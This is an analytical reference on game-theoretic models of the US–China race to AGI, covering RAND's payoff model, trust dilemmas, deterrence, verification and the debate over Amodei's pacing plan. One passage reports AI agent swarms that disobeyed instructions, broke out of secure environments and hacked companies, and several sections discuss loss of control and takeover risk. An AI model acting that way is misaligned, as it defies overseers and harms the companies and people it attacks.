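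*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms instead of states. In the model, firms race when the market for AGI is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A calculation that comes out against racing may therefore do little to stop a race.

Two models from 2026 resemble niplav's more closely because they include both the harm from losing and the risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. They leave open how bad a catastrophe would be relative to defeat.

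Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), adds a race to an economic model of how much danger a society should accept in exchange for growth. In the model, each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries about a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The loser of the race consumes 20 to 30 per cent less than the winner. Currie bases this range on Japan, which lost the Second World War and by 1980 had an income per person about 77 per cent of the American level.

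A planner who cared about everyone would stop after 40 units of AI use, with a 67 per cent chance of survival. In one example of a close race, where the loser forfeits 30 per cent, the leader continues to 139 units and the chance of survival falls to 25 per cent. The leader does this to deter the follower, who will accept defeat only once rich enough that extra consumption is no longer worth the extra danger. Expected welfare is 4.9 in the race, 6 if AI is never used, and 6.7 under the planner's choice. If the lead were twice as large, the leader could stop at 40 units and still win.

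| | niplav | Roussel and colleagues | Currie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with a race | 10% if the US wins, 20% if China wins | 15% | 75% |
| Risk without a race | 15% | 0% | 33% |
| Value of losing safely, if winning is 1 and catastrophe 0 | 0.84 | Left open | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| What not racing means | China develops AGI alone | A pause, with a chance of still winning | A planner chooses for everyone |
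| Which is better | Racing, narrowly | Depends on the harm from catastrophe and on the rival | Not racing, unless the leader is far ahead |

The values in the third row for Currie's model follow from its equations. They are so high because everyone in the model ends up very rich. Consumption in the close race grows about a millionfold, so losing 30 per cent of it hardly matters. The model leaves out censorship, a police state and lock-in, so people who fear a Chinese victory for those reasons will think it greatly understates the harm of defeat. Its risks are also a poor forecast of the next few years, because the close race would last 139 years if a unit of AI use is a year, as it is in the model Currie builds on.

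niplav's values fit into the model by Roussel and colleagues quite well. The figure of 0.84 lies between that model's two thresholds for evenly matched states, about 0.61 if the rival pauses and 0.90 if it races, which are the same whether the winner takes everything or only 70 per cent of the advantage. A government with niplav's values should therefore pause if China pauses and race if China races.

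## What changes when the rival can respond or agree to slow down?

Two governments with niplav's values could avoid a race, but each would need some confidence that the other had stopped. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that confidence would be enough and when both sides would cheat anyway.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

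In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the AI race has this structure, a treaty would fail even between countries that trusted each other, because each would gain by cheating on a rival that complied.

A coordination game offers more hope. In one version, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag has no reason to leave, but one who expects the other to chase a rabbit should do the same. If the AI race is like this, two countries that had both slowed down would not want to cheat, but they would have to prove to each other that they had slowed down.

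Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty because he thought the temptation to break out of it would be too strong. In effect, he treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether he is right depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race using four numbers. Two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one, at the same time and without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B.

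If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries bear a cost c, which covers misaligned AI, misuse by individuals and war between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

- Both cautious: each gets 0.5A + 0.5B.
- One accelerates: it gets (1 − x)A + xB − c, and the cautious country gets xA + (1 − x)B − c.
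- Both accelerate: each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c.

Suppose the rival is cautious. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the cost c. Accelerating therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c whether or not the first one accelerates too. Accelerating raises the first country's chance of winning from x to one half, which is worth the same amount as before, without adding to c. In this model, a country should therefore answer acceleration with acceleration. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. When c is larger than the gain, it is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

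On the scale from the break-even calculation, let A be 1, B be 0.5 (the middle value used for a rival victory), and x be 0.1. Accelerating is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| A country's own situation | Payoff if c = 0.1 | Payoff if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are cautious | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It accelerates alone | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| It is cautious while the rival accelerates | 0.45 | 0.25 |
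| Both accelerate | 0.65 | 0.45 |

At c = 0.1, a country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 0.65 when they could have had 0.75. At c = 0.3, a country does better by staying cautious if its rival is cautious too.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the size of c, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If c is zero, as Trump's remarks imply, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are worth the same, so there is nothing to negotiate about. In this model, one government that dismisses the danger is enough to start a race, because the other's best response is to race too, however much it fears the danger.

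### What if a second racer adds to the danger?

That last result comes from the single assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so accelerating in response to a rival does not raise c. This is hard to reconcile with the models in which a competitor close behind makes the leader cut safety. Abraham and colleagues mention that relaxing the assumption would change the game, but do not work out how.

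The following step is this reference's own extension of RAND's model. Let e be the extra cost that both countries bear when the second one accelerates as well, so that each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c − e if both race. A country whose rival is already accelerating now compares that payoff with the xA + (1 − x)B − c it would get by staying cautious. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and accelerating is the best reply only if:

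(0.5 − x)(A − B) > e

The rival's acceleration has already caused the damage that c measures, so only further damage counts. With the gain from accelerating still at 0.2, four games are possible.

| | e is less than 0.2 | e is more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **c is less than 0.2** | Both accelerate (prisoner's dilemma) | One accelerates and the other holds back (chicken) |
| **c is more than 0.2** | Both accelerate or both hold back (coordination game) | Both hold back |

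In the bottom right corner, a country should be cautious even if it is certain that its rival will race. Pausing there would probably let China build AGI first, but this is no reason to race, because racing would be even worse.

The game in the top right corner is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. RAND's study finds chicken possible only under conditions it describes as unrealistic, such as a cautious country being more likely to come first. Once e is in the model, chicken can occur without such conditions. It may also be the most dangerous of the four games, since each government gains by convincing the other that it will never slow down. If both commit themselves to never slowing down, both get the worst available result.

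The size of e depends on how careful a lone racer would be. A country with no close rival might take its time at the critical moments, and a pursuer would prevent that. But if the lone racer would be reckless anyway, a second reckless project may add little risk and mostly change whose AI goes wrong. niplav's figures fit both views, since the averages in the original calculation imply an e close to zero, while niplav's later, higher estimates put it at about 15 percentage points of risk.

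For a country with a comfortable lead, even a small e would be enough to rule out accelerating. RAND gives the two sides even odds, but suppose a cautious United States would beat an accelerating China 80 per cent of the time, and that accelerating as well would raise this to 90. The gain would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the United States should match China's acceleration only if doing so would add less than about 5 percentage points of risk.

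### When cheating can be answered

Governments do not choose a pace once and keep it. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a version in which both countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Both countries promise to be cautious, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on. The full condition for keeping the promise includes the returns that each country earns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If those are the same at either pace, it simplifies to:

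c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A state that cheats gets a head start for only one round. If AGI arrives in that round, the cheating has probably worked. Otherwise, the rival accelerates too, and the cheating state has brought on the danger without keeping its advantage. With c at 0.1, cheating is always worthwhile in the one-off game, but in the repeated game it is worthwhile only if AGI is at least 50 per cent likely to arrive before the rival can respond.

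A round lasts as long as a rival needs to notice cheating and catch up. Suppose that late in the race AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any month. If the rival needs a year to respond, there is a 72 per cent chance that AGI arrives first, and c has to exceed about 0.14 to deter cheating. If the rival needs only a month, c has to exceed 0.02. Better monitoring can reassure countries that already want to comply, and by shortening the response time it can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is stable.

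The simplified condition probably overstates how easy it is to sustain cooperation, though. Faster development brings in customers and investment long before AGI, and the more a country earns from accelerating now, the harder it is to slow down.

### Why other models give different answers

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that cares above all about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

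Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think an agreement could survive quite poor verification. In the RAND example with c at 0.3, which is also a coordination game, the threshold is 67 per cent.

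The difference comes almost entirely from the value of 2 given to winning the race alone, which makes that outcome hardly better than a free-for-all and far worse than nobody building anything. Someone who expects an American superintelligence to be obedient and its owners to be decent will not accept that number, and Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely a loss of control is. Their argument is strongest against those who stress how overwhelming the winner's power would be, because that power makes each of the three dangers worse.

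They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which the United States considers as bad as extinction, so it should go ahead. But the 20 per cent is a forecast of what China will do, and an agreement that brought it below 10 per cent would reverse the decision even if American values stayed the same.

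The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A side that wins with an obedient AI gets W and the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both get D, a large negative number. When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W + qD, and this is less than 0 if:

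q > W / (W + |D|)

If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, an agreement is stable only when the risk is above 50 per cent. This threshold falls to 10 per cent if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. On the scale used earlier, where winning is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, the threshold is one minus the value of a world without superintelligence. A person who values that world at 0.9 should keep to an agreement if the risk is above 10 per cent.

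The formula has no term for losing, because nobody can lose when the rival has really stopped. The only reason to cheat is then the prize. By this reasoning, governments that race out of fear should find it easier to stop than governments that race out of ambition. However, a reader of the essay pointed out that the prize for an individual leader might include a cure for ageing. W may be very large for a leader who expects to die without AGI.

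In RAND's game, by contrast, fear of losing accounts for half of the temptation to race, because one of the two countries builds AGI even when both are cautious. RAND's game therefore fits a slowdown in which development continues at a safer pace, while the essay fits a moratorium. A moratorium is easier to keep once everyone has stopped, since nobody is about to lose, but both countries have to give up much more.

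The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and firing it are the same act. A country can own nuclear missiles for decades and use them only to retaliate, but a country that has held back from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. That figure is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be at most as bad as victory would be good. His point about secrecy still holds, because being the only side to hold back is the worst position in the essay's model. In a later comment, the author noted that, as an exception, holding back can be best even against a rival that builds if a losing country's runaway AI could also cause a catastrophe. In the extended RAND game, e has the same effect.

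*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the most pessimistic results. In Root's basic game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play makes the rivalry worse. But cooperation becomes possible again once Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misalignment. Repeated play hurts in this study but helps in the other RAND study, so neither result should be quoted as a general law.

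| | If both hold back | When it pays to cheat on a cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still builds AGI, at lower risk | When the better chance of winning is worth more than c |
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | Never |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | When the chance of losing control is below W / (W + \|D\|) |
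| Root | Both economies grow fastest | Always in the basic game, but perhaps not once shared risks are large |

The four papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Racing is not inevitable in any of them, and in each the danger of catastrophe makes cooperation possible. A government that plays down the danger to justify racing also removes its rival's main reason to believe that it would ever stop.

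### Options between racing and ceding

The leader in the race can unilaterally use part of its lead to work on safety. The earlier estimates suggest that the United States could do some of this, but how much depends on China's response. American caution shortens the lead only by the time it takes if China keeps to its present pace, but if China sprints when it sees the gap closing, the United States may have to stop being careful just as the systems become dangerous. A single company has even less room to slow down. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who leads the field.

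Deterrence works by making it pointless to race alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, for example by hacking it, much as nuclear powers threaten retaliation. In the RAND game, this would remove the head start a player gets by accelerating alone. Deterrence needs no treaty, and it answers Ash's complaint that there is no way to retaliate, because the sabotage happens before the AI is finished.

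A government has to decide, on incomplete intelligence, when a rival has gone too far. If it waits too long, sabotage won't help, but if it acts too early, it attacks a nuclear power over a commercial training run. Katzke and Futerman expect a worried rival to consider conventional or even limited nuclear strikes as well as hacking, and they cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. They also argue that poor security would let the rival steal the leader's work and keep pace, while good security may lead the rival to conclude that force is the only way left to stop the leader. The rival might not attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

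Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving whatever happens, with a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

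In RAND's formula, this kind of resilience also makes it easier to stop racing, because a country that could live safely with coming second has a higher B. If B rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the gain from accelerating falls from 0.2 to 0.08. With c at 0.1, that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A country can defend itself against the consequences of losing without the rival's cooperation, but the full effect requires both countries to feel safer, since either one can still be tempted to cheat.

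A verified slowdown would offer the most safety but also require the most from both governments. The technical difficulty is letting inspectors see enough to confirm that a country is complying without revealing its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off is why arms control treaties are rare. Agreements are easiest when the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and is not yet in use throughout the economy. In 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could find and would have no role in the economy until it was finished.

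That argument is less convincing now, because AI companies use their commercial models to build the next generation and run research and paid services on the same kinds of chips. Satellite images can show the building, but not which of the two is happening inside. Inspectors would need access to the computers or the staff, and that kind of access gives away secrets. Katzke and Futerman are still right that inspection need not be perfect. It has to be quick enough that cheating is not worth the risk, and late in the race that could mean detecting it within weeks.

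Work on the tools has some support inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down if it became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A country that develops ways to verify an agreement gives up none of its lead by doing so, and it can decide later whether to use them.

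### The dispute over *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei borrowed the statement's name for the essay that proposed his three-step plan. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training or technical progress, and he wants companies to do this. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and thinks they are the key to verifying any promise about pace. He notes that some forms of coordination between competing companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

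He wants America to slow down and to move further ahead of China at the same time. The essay calls a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the United States and the world. It urges Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

In the model, these aims can be compatible. Suppose America would be first 80 per cent of the time if both countries were cautious. Cheating could raise America's chance to 90 per cent, or China's from 20 to 50 per cent. If each side values the other's victory at 0.5, cheating is worth 0.05 to America and 0.15 to China. If c is 0.1, America would keep the agreement and China would break it. If a chip shortage kept China from reaching more than 30 per cent by cheating, its gain would also fall to 0.05 and both would comply. However, this assumes that China has already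 signed an agreement under which it would probably come second, and the chip limits are part of why it is reluctant to sign.

Critics who want to beat China objected to the slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's answer that whoever wins AI wins. The plan's first two steps bind only companies in democratic countries, so they would slow America whether or not China joined. The benefit to China would depend on the size of the slowdown. Parrack's estimate suggests that even a large slowdown would shrink America's lead only a little, though the estimate probably understates how easily followers catch up.

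Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would bring military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best models would lead to domination, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances would count for so little. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it. His questions about domination are fair, and they apply equally to the benefits America could expect from a narrow lead of its own.

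Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying that he was doing so. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". The adviser cited research in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, but conceded that the research did not cover leaders. Leaders have signed arms treaties with governments they had insulted for years, but they usually had something to offer in return.

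The official Chinese response was hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while demanding restrictions meant to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both objections are about the terms, not about whether AI could escape control. Xiang's is the more serious, because a country that expects to come second under an agreement will want something for signing it. One possibility is access to the benefits of American AI, which would also raise B for China.

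A commentary from China's Fudan University on Anthropic's June proposal is less dismissive of slowing down. It describes the proposal as a conditional pause, in which laboratories in several countries would stop together under effective verification, and observes that this could work only if both the United States and China took part.

### What came of the Trump-Xi talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington less than two weeks after the essay appeared. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

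China and the US agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round set for November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters. KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

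A channel of this kind does not limit anyone's development, so it does not change the payoffs of racing, but it could still help. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers by accident, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Incident reports would also give both governments some of the same evidence about how dangerous the systems are. In RAND's model, an agreement becomes stable only when both countries believe that c is larger than the gain from racing, and they are more likely to both believe this if they see the same accidents.

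The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Neither step would commit the United States to slowing down, and it could begin both while continuing to race.

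## Do these comparisons understate the misalignment risk?

Some comparisons understate the misalignment risk by leaving it out. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules, said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. His answer addressed the rivalry but not misalignment. Explicit calculations include the risk but may still set it too low. niplav's program used much lower risk estimates than niplav believed, and using the higher estimates reversed its result.

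Critics of racing have several reasons to expect such errors, and defenders of racing accuse the critics of errors in the other direction.

### A victory needs an obedient AI

A state can dominate the world with AGI only if the AGI obeys it. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard thinks he forgets this when he turns to China and assumes that the same systems will remain obedient tools of the state. This criticism is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei says there that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. The mistake is more common in political speeches, where politicians assume that a Chinese lead would result in Chinese rule.

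The break-even formula already accounts for loss of control through the factor 1 − m in the rival term. The table shows its effect in the worked example, where v is 0.5 and racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. The middle column excludes any risk that racing adds.

| Chance of catastrophe if one's own side holds back (m) | Chance that racing turns a rival victory into one's own | Break-even risk |
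|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 19 points |
| 50% | 20% | 10.5 points |
| 90% | 4% | 2 points |

Omitting the factor gives 21 points in every row. The error is small at 10 per cent, but at 90 per cent it makes the acceptable risk ten times too high.

Defenders of racing can answer that pessimists also have less to lose. If 90 per cent of futures end in catastrophe anyway, racing can add at most 10 percentage points to the risk. In every row of the table, racing is the better bet if it destroys less than about 21 per cent of the remaining chance of a good outcome. We can't tell from pessimism alone whether it would destroy more than that.

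The reason for the pessimism matters more. In an earlier example, alignment had a 50 per cent chance of being easy, a 20 per cent chance of being hopeless, and a 30 per cent chance of depending on effort. Racing added 15 percentage points of risk, and the break-even figure was about 16, so racing was narrowly justified. Suppose a pessimist raises the chance that alignment is hopeless to 60 per cent and lowers the chance that it is easy to 10 per cent. The chance that it depends on effort is still 30 per cent, so racing still adds 15 points, but the break-even figure falls to 7 and the country should hold back. If the pessimist instead reduces the other two chances in proportion, racing adds 7.5 points against a break-even figure of 7.8, and the country should still race.

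The argument is a sound correction to any comparison that assumes a rival wins if it builds AGI first. But it is a reason to hold back only for people who think alignment is difficult and extra care would still help.

### Who else bears the risk?

An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the whole world shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. It concludes that each state's rational move is to ignore the risk.

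That conclusion goes too far. A factory owner who pollutes a river may lose little because the people downstream suffer most of the damage, but a country that causes a misalignment catastrophe loses everything along with everyone else. So a selfish government can ignore the risk only if its actions won't change that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue against racing from national self-interest alone, and think the same arguments defeat the moral case for it.

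A national calculation leaves out people who share the danger but gain little from an American victory. In the earlier example, Americans lose half the value of their lives if China wins, and everyone else loses a tenth. For an American who counts only Americans, v is 0.5 and the break-even risk is 19 points. Counting everyone alive equally raises v to 0.88 and lowers the break-even risk to about 4 points. Other countries may also suffer from the contest itself. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* warns that it could harm middle powers trying to build AI outside the rivalry.

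However, some foreigners would lose more than Americans from a Chinese victory, most obviously the Taiwanese. If we also count future people, the break-even risk depends on how likely society is to recover from the rival's rule. Suppose permanent rule by the rival would preserve a tenth of the future's value. The break-even risk is then about 17 points if the chance of eventual recovery is 50 per cent, and about 34 if it is 5 per cent, well above the selfish American's 19. Counting more people therefore favours caution only if most of them could live tolerably under the rival, or if its rule would probably end.

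### An enemy people can picture

Americans have experience with hostile states but not with superintelligence. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that people took the Soviet satellite Sputnik as proof in 1957 that the United States was falling behind. In January 2025 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" for AI. The reaction to Sputnik should have been a warning, because American politicians went on to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite photographs later showed that the United States was far ahead.

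Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. They also worry that apparent success in aligning early AGI will make people complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

This bias would make estimates of m and d in the formula too low. An error in d changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the break-even point. When v is 0.5, that point is 19 points, so someone who habitually halves the added risk will race by mistake if the true figure is between 19 and 38 points, and will choose correctly otherwise.

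Unfamiliar dangers can also frighten people more than they should, and a century of films about murderous robots has accustomed audiences to fearing machines. A dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow is just as unfamiliar, and people who imagine it as present-day China with better surveillance may be underestimating the harm of a rival's victory.

Misaligned AI has also become easier to picture. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) lists recent reports of swarms of AI agents that disobeyed instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams is on the board of a political fundraising group that supports AI guardrails, but the incidents are real. They show that AI can act against its makers' wishes, though a hacked company gives little idea of what losing control of the world would be like. Unfamiliarity is a good reason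 to check whether one has dismissed a danger too quickly, but it is no basis for deciding how many points to add.

### Who gains from the story of a race?

Voters and most politicians cannot measure the danger or China's progress for themselves, so they rely on people who may profit from the answers they give. Transformer traces how technology companies have used the race with China. The history draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and two others.

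In 2017, by this account, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies like facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. In 2024, when California considered a bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's later suggestions for Trump's AI plan, which included looser copyright rules, mentioned China more than 30 times.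 Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington also changed its focus, from worrying in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying about China in particular. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led lawmakers to sacrifice regulation at home.

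People who gain from a race have reason to exaggerate both the harm and the likelihood of a rival victory, and the two errors compound. Suppose the best estimates are that v is 0.5 and that America would win 80 per cent of the time without racing and 90 per cent with it. The break-even risk is then about 5 points. If lobbyists persuade a government that v is 0.3 and that America would win only half the time without racing, the break-even risk rises to 27 points.

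None of this shows that the lobbyists are wrong. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, and the history it recounts includes people who feared AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's strategy against China. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is its main funder.

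People who warn about misalignment also face accusations of self-interest. In September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Chinese state media article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) said the executives' real aim was to keep control of the market, noting that their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. If people on both sides have something to gain, we cannot use their motives to judge which side is right.

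Ó hÉigeartaigh's main finding, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh adds in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing. Transformer supplies some of the evidence about China that outsiders can check. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

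Published plans would not reveal a secret decision to race, but anyone who says that China is already racing should offer better evidence than American speeches.

### Why racing may fail on its own terms

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of what advocates believe and argue that racing is still a bad idea. They attribute four assumptions to the advocates:

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
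2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. National security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

They also describe three supporting arguments. A faster pace brings the benefits of AGI sooner. A slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them. And an intelligence explosion would bring both AGI and a decisive advantage closer.

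Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four assumptions and argue that the risks are still larger than advocates admit. The five catastrophes they consider are misaligned AGI, the misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Solving alignment would directly prevent only misaligned AGI, and any of the five could happen long after someone had won the race. As an illustration, if each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

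Misuse by the winner is already counted in the value of each side's victory, so adding it to d would exaggerate the case against racing. These dangers may also offset one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning that AGI will not seize power could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Many of the remedies are social, and racing leaves less time for them. Governments have to pass laws, negotiate with rivals and persuade the public, and faster AI research does little to speed any of this up.

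Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge the claim that safety research benefits from speed. Much of this research aims to find out when a system has become dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A race might bring in enough money and AI labour to make up for the lost time, but they expect competition to direct most of both towards getting ahead.

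They then question whether winning the race would bring dominance. To dominate, a country might need a system at capability level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and theft could prevent that gap. People generally rate AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, but keeping out a determined state requires level five. An intelligence explosion could create a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

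Together, these corrections might change the decision even if none would alone. In the worked example with v at 0.5, suppose an advocate thinks racing adds 10 points of risk, below the break-even figure of 19. Racing is still the better choice if the added risk is 15 points, or if racing raises the chance of winning to only 70 per cent, which lowers the break-even figure to 11. If both corrections apply, racing is the worse choice, because the added risk of 15 points exceeds the break-even figure of 11.

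The payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* show what each step of the argument contributes. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| View of the race | Both hold back | One races: payoff to the racer | One races: payoff to the other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With larger risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a less certain prize as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
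| With the benefits of cooperation as well | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the larger risks alone don't change the game. It becomes a stag hunt only in the last row. Taken literally, the payoffs in that row mean that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in three.

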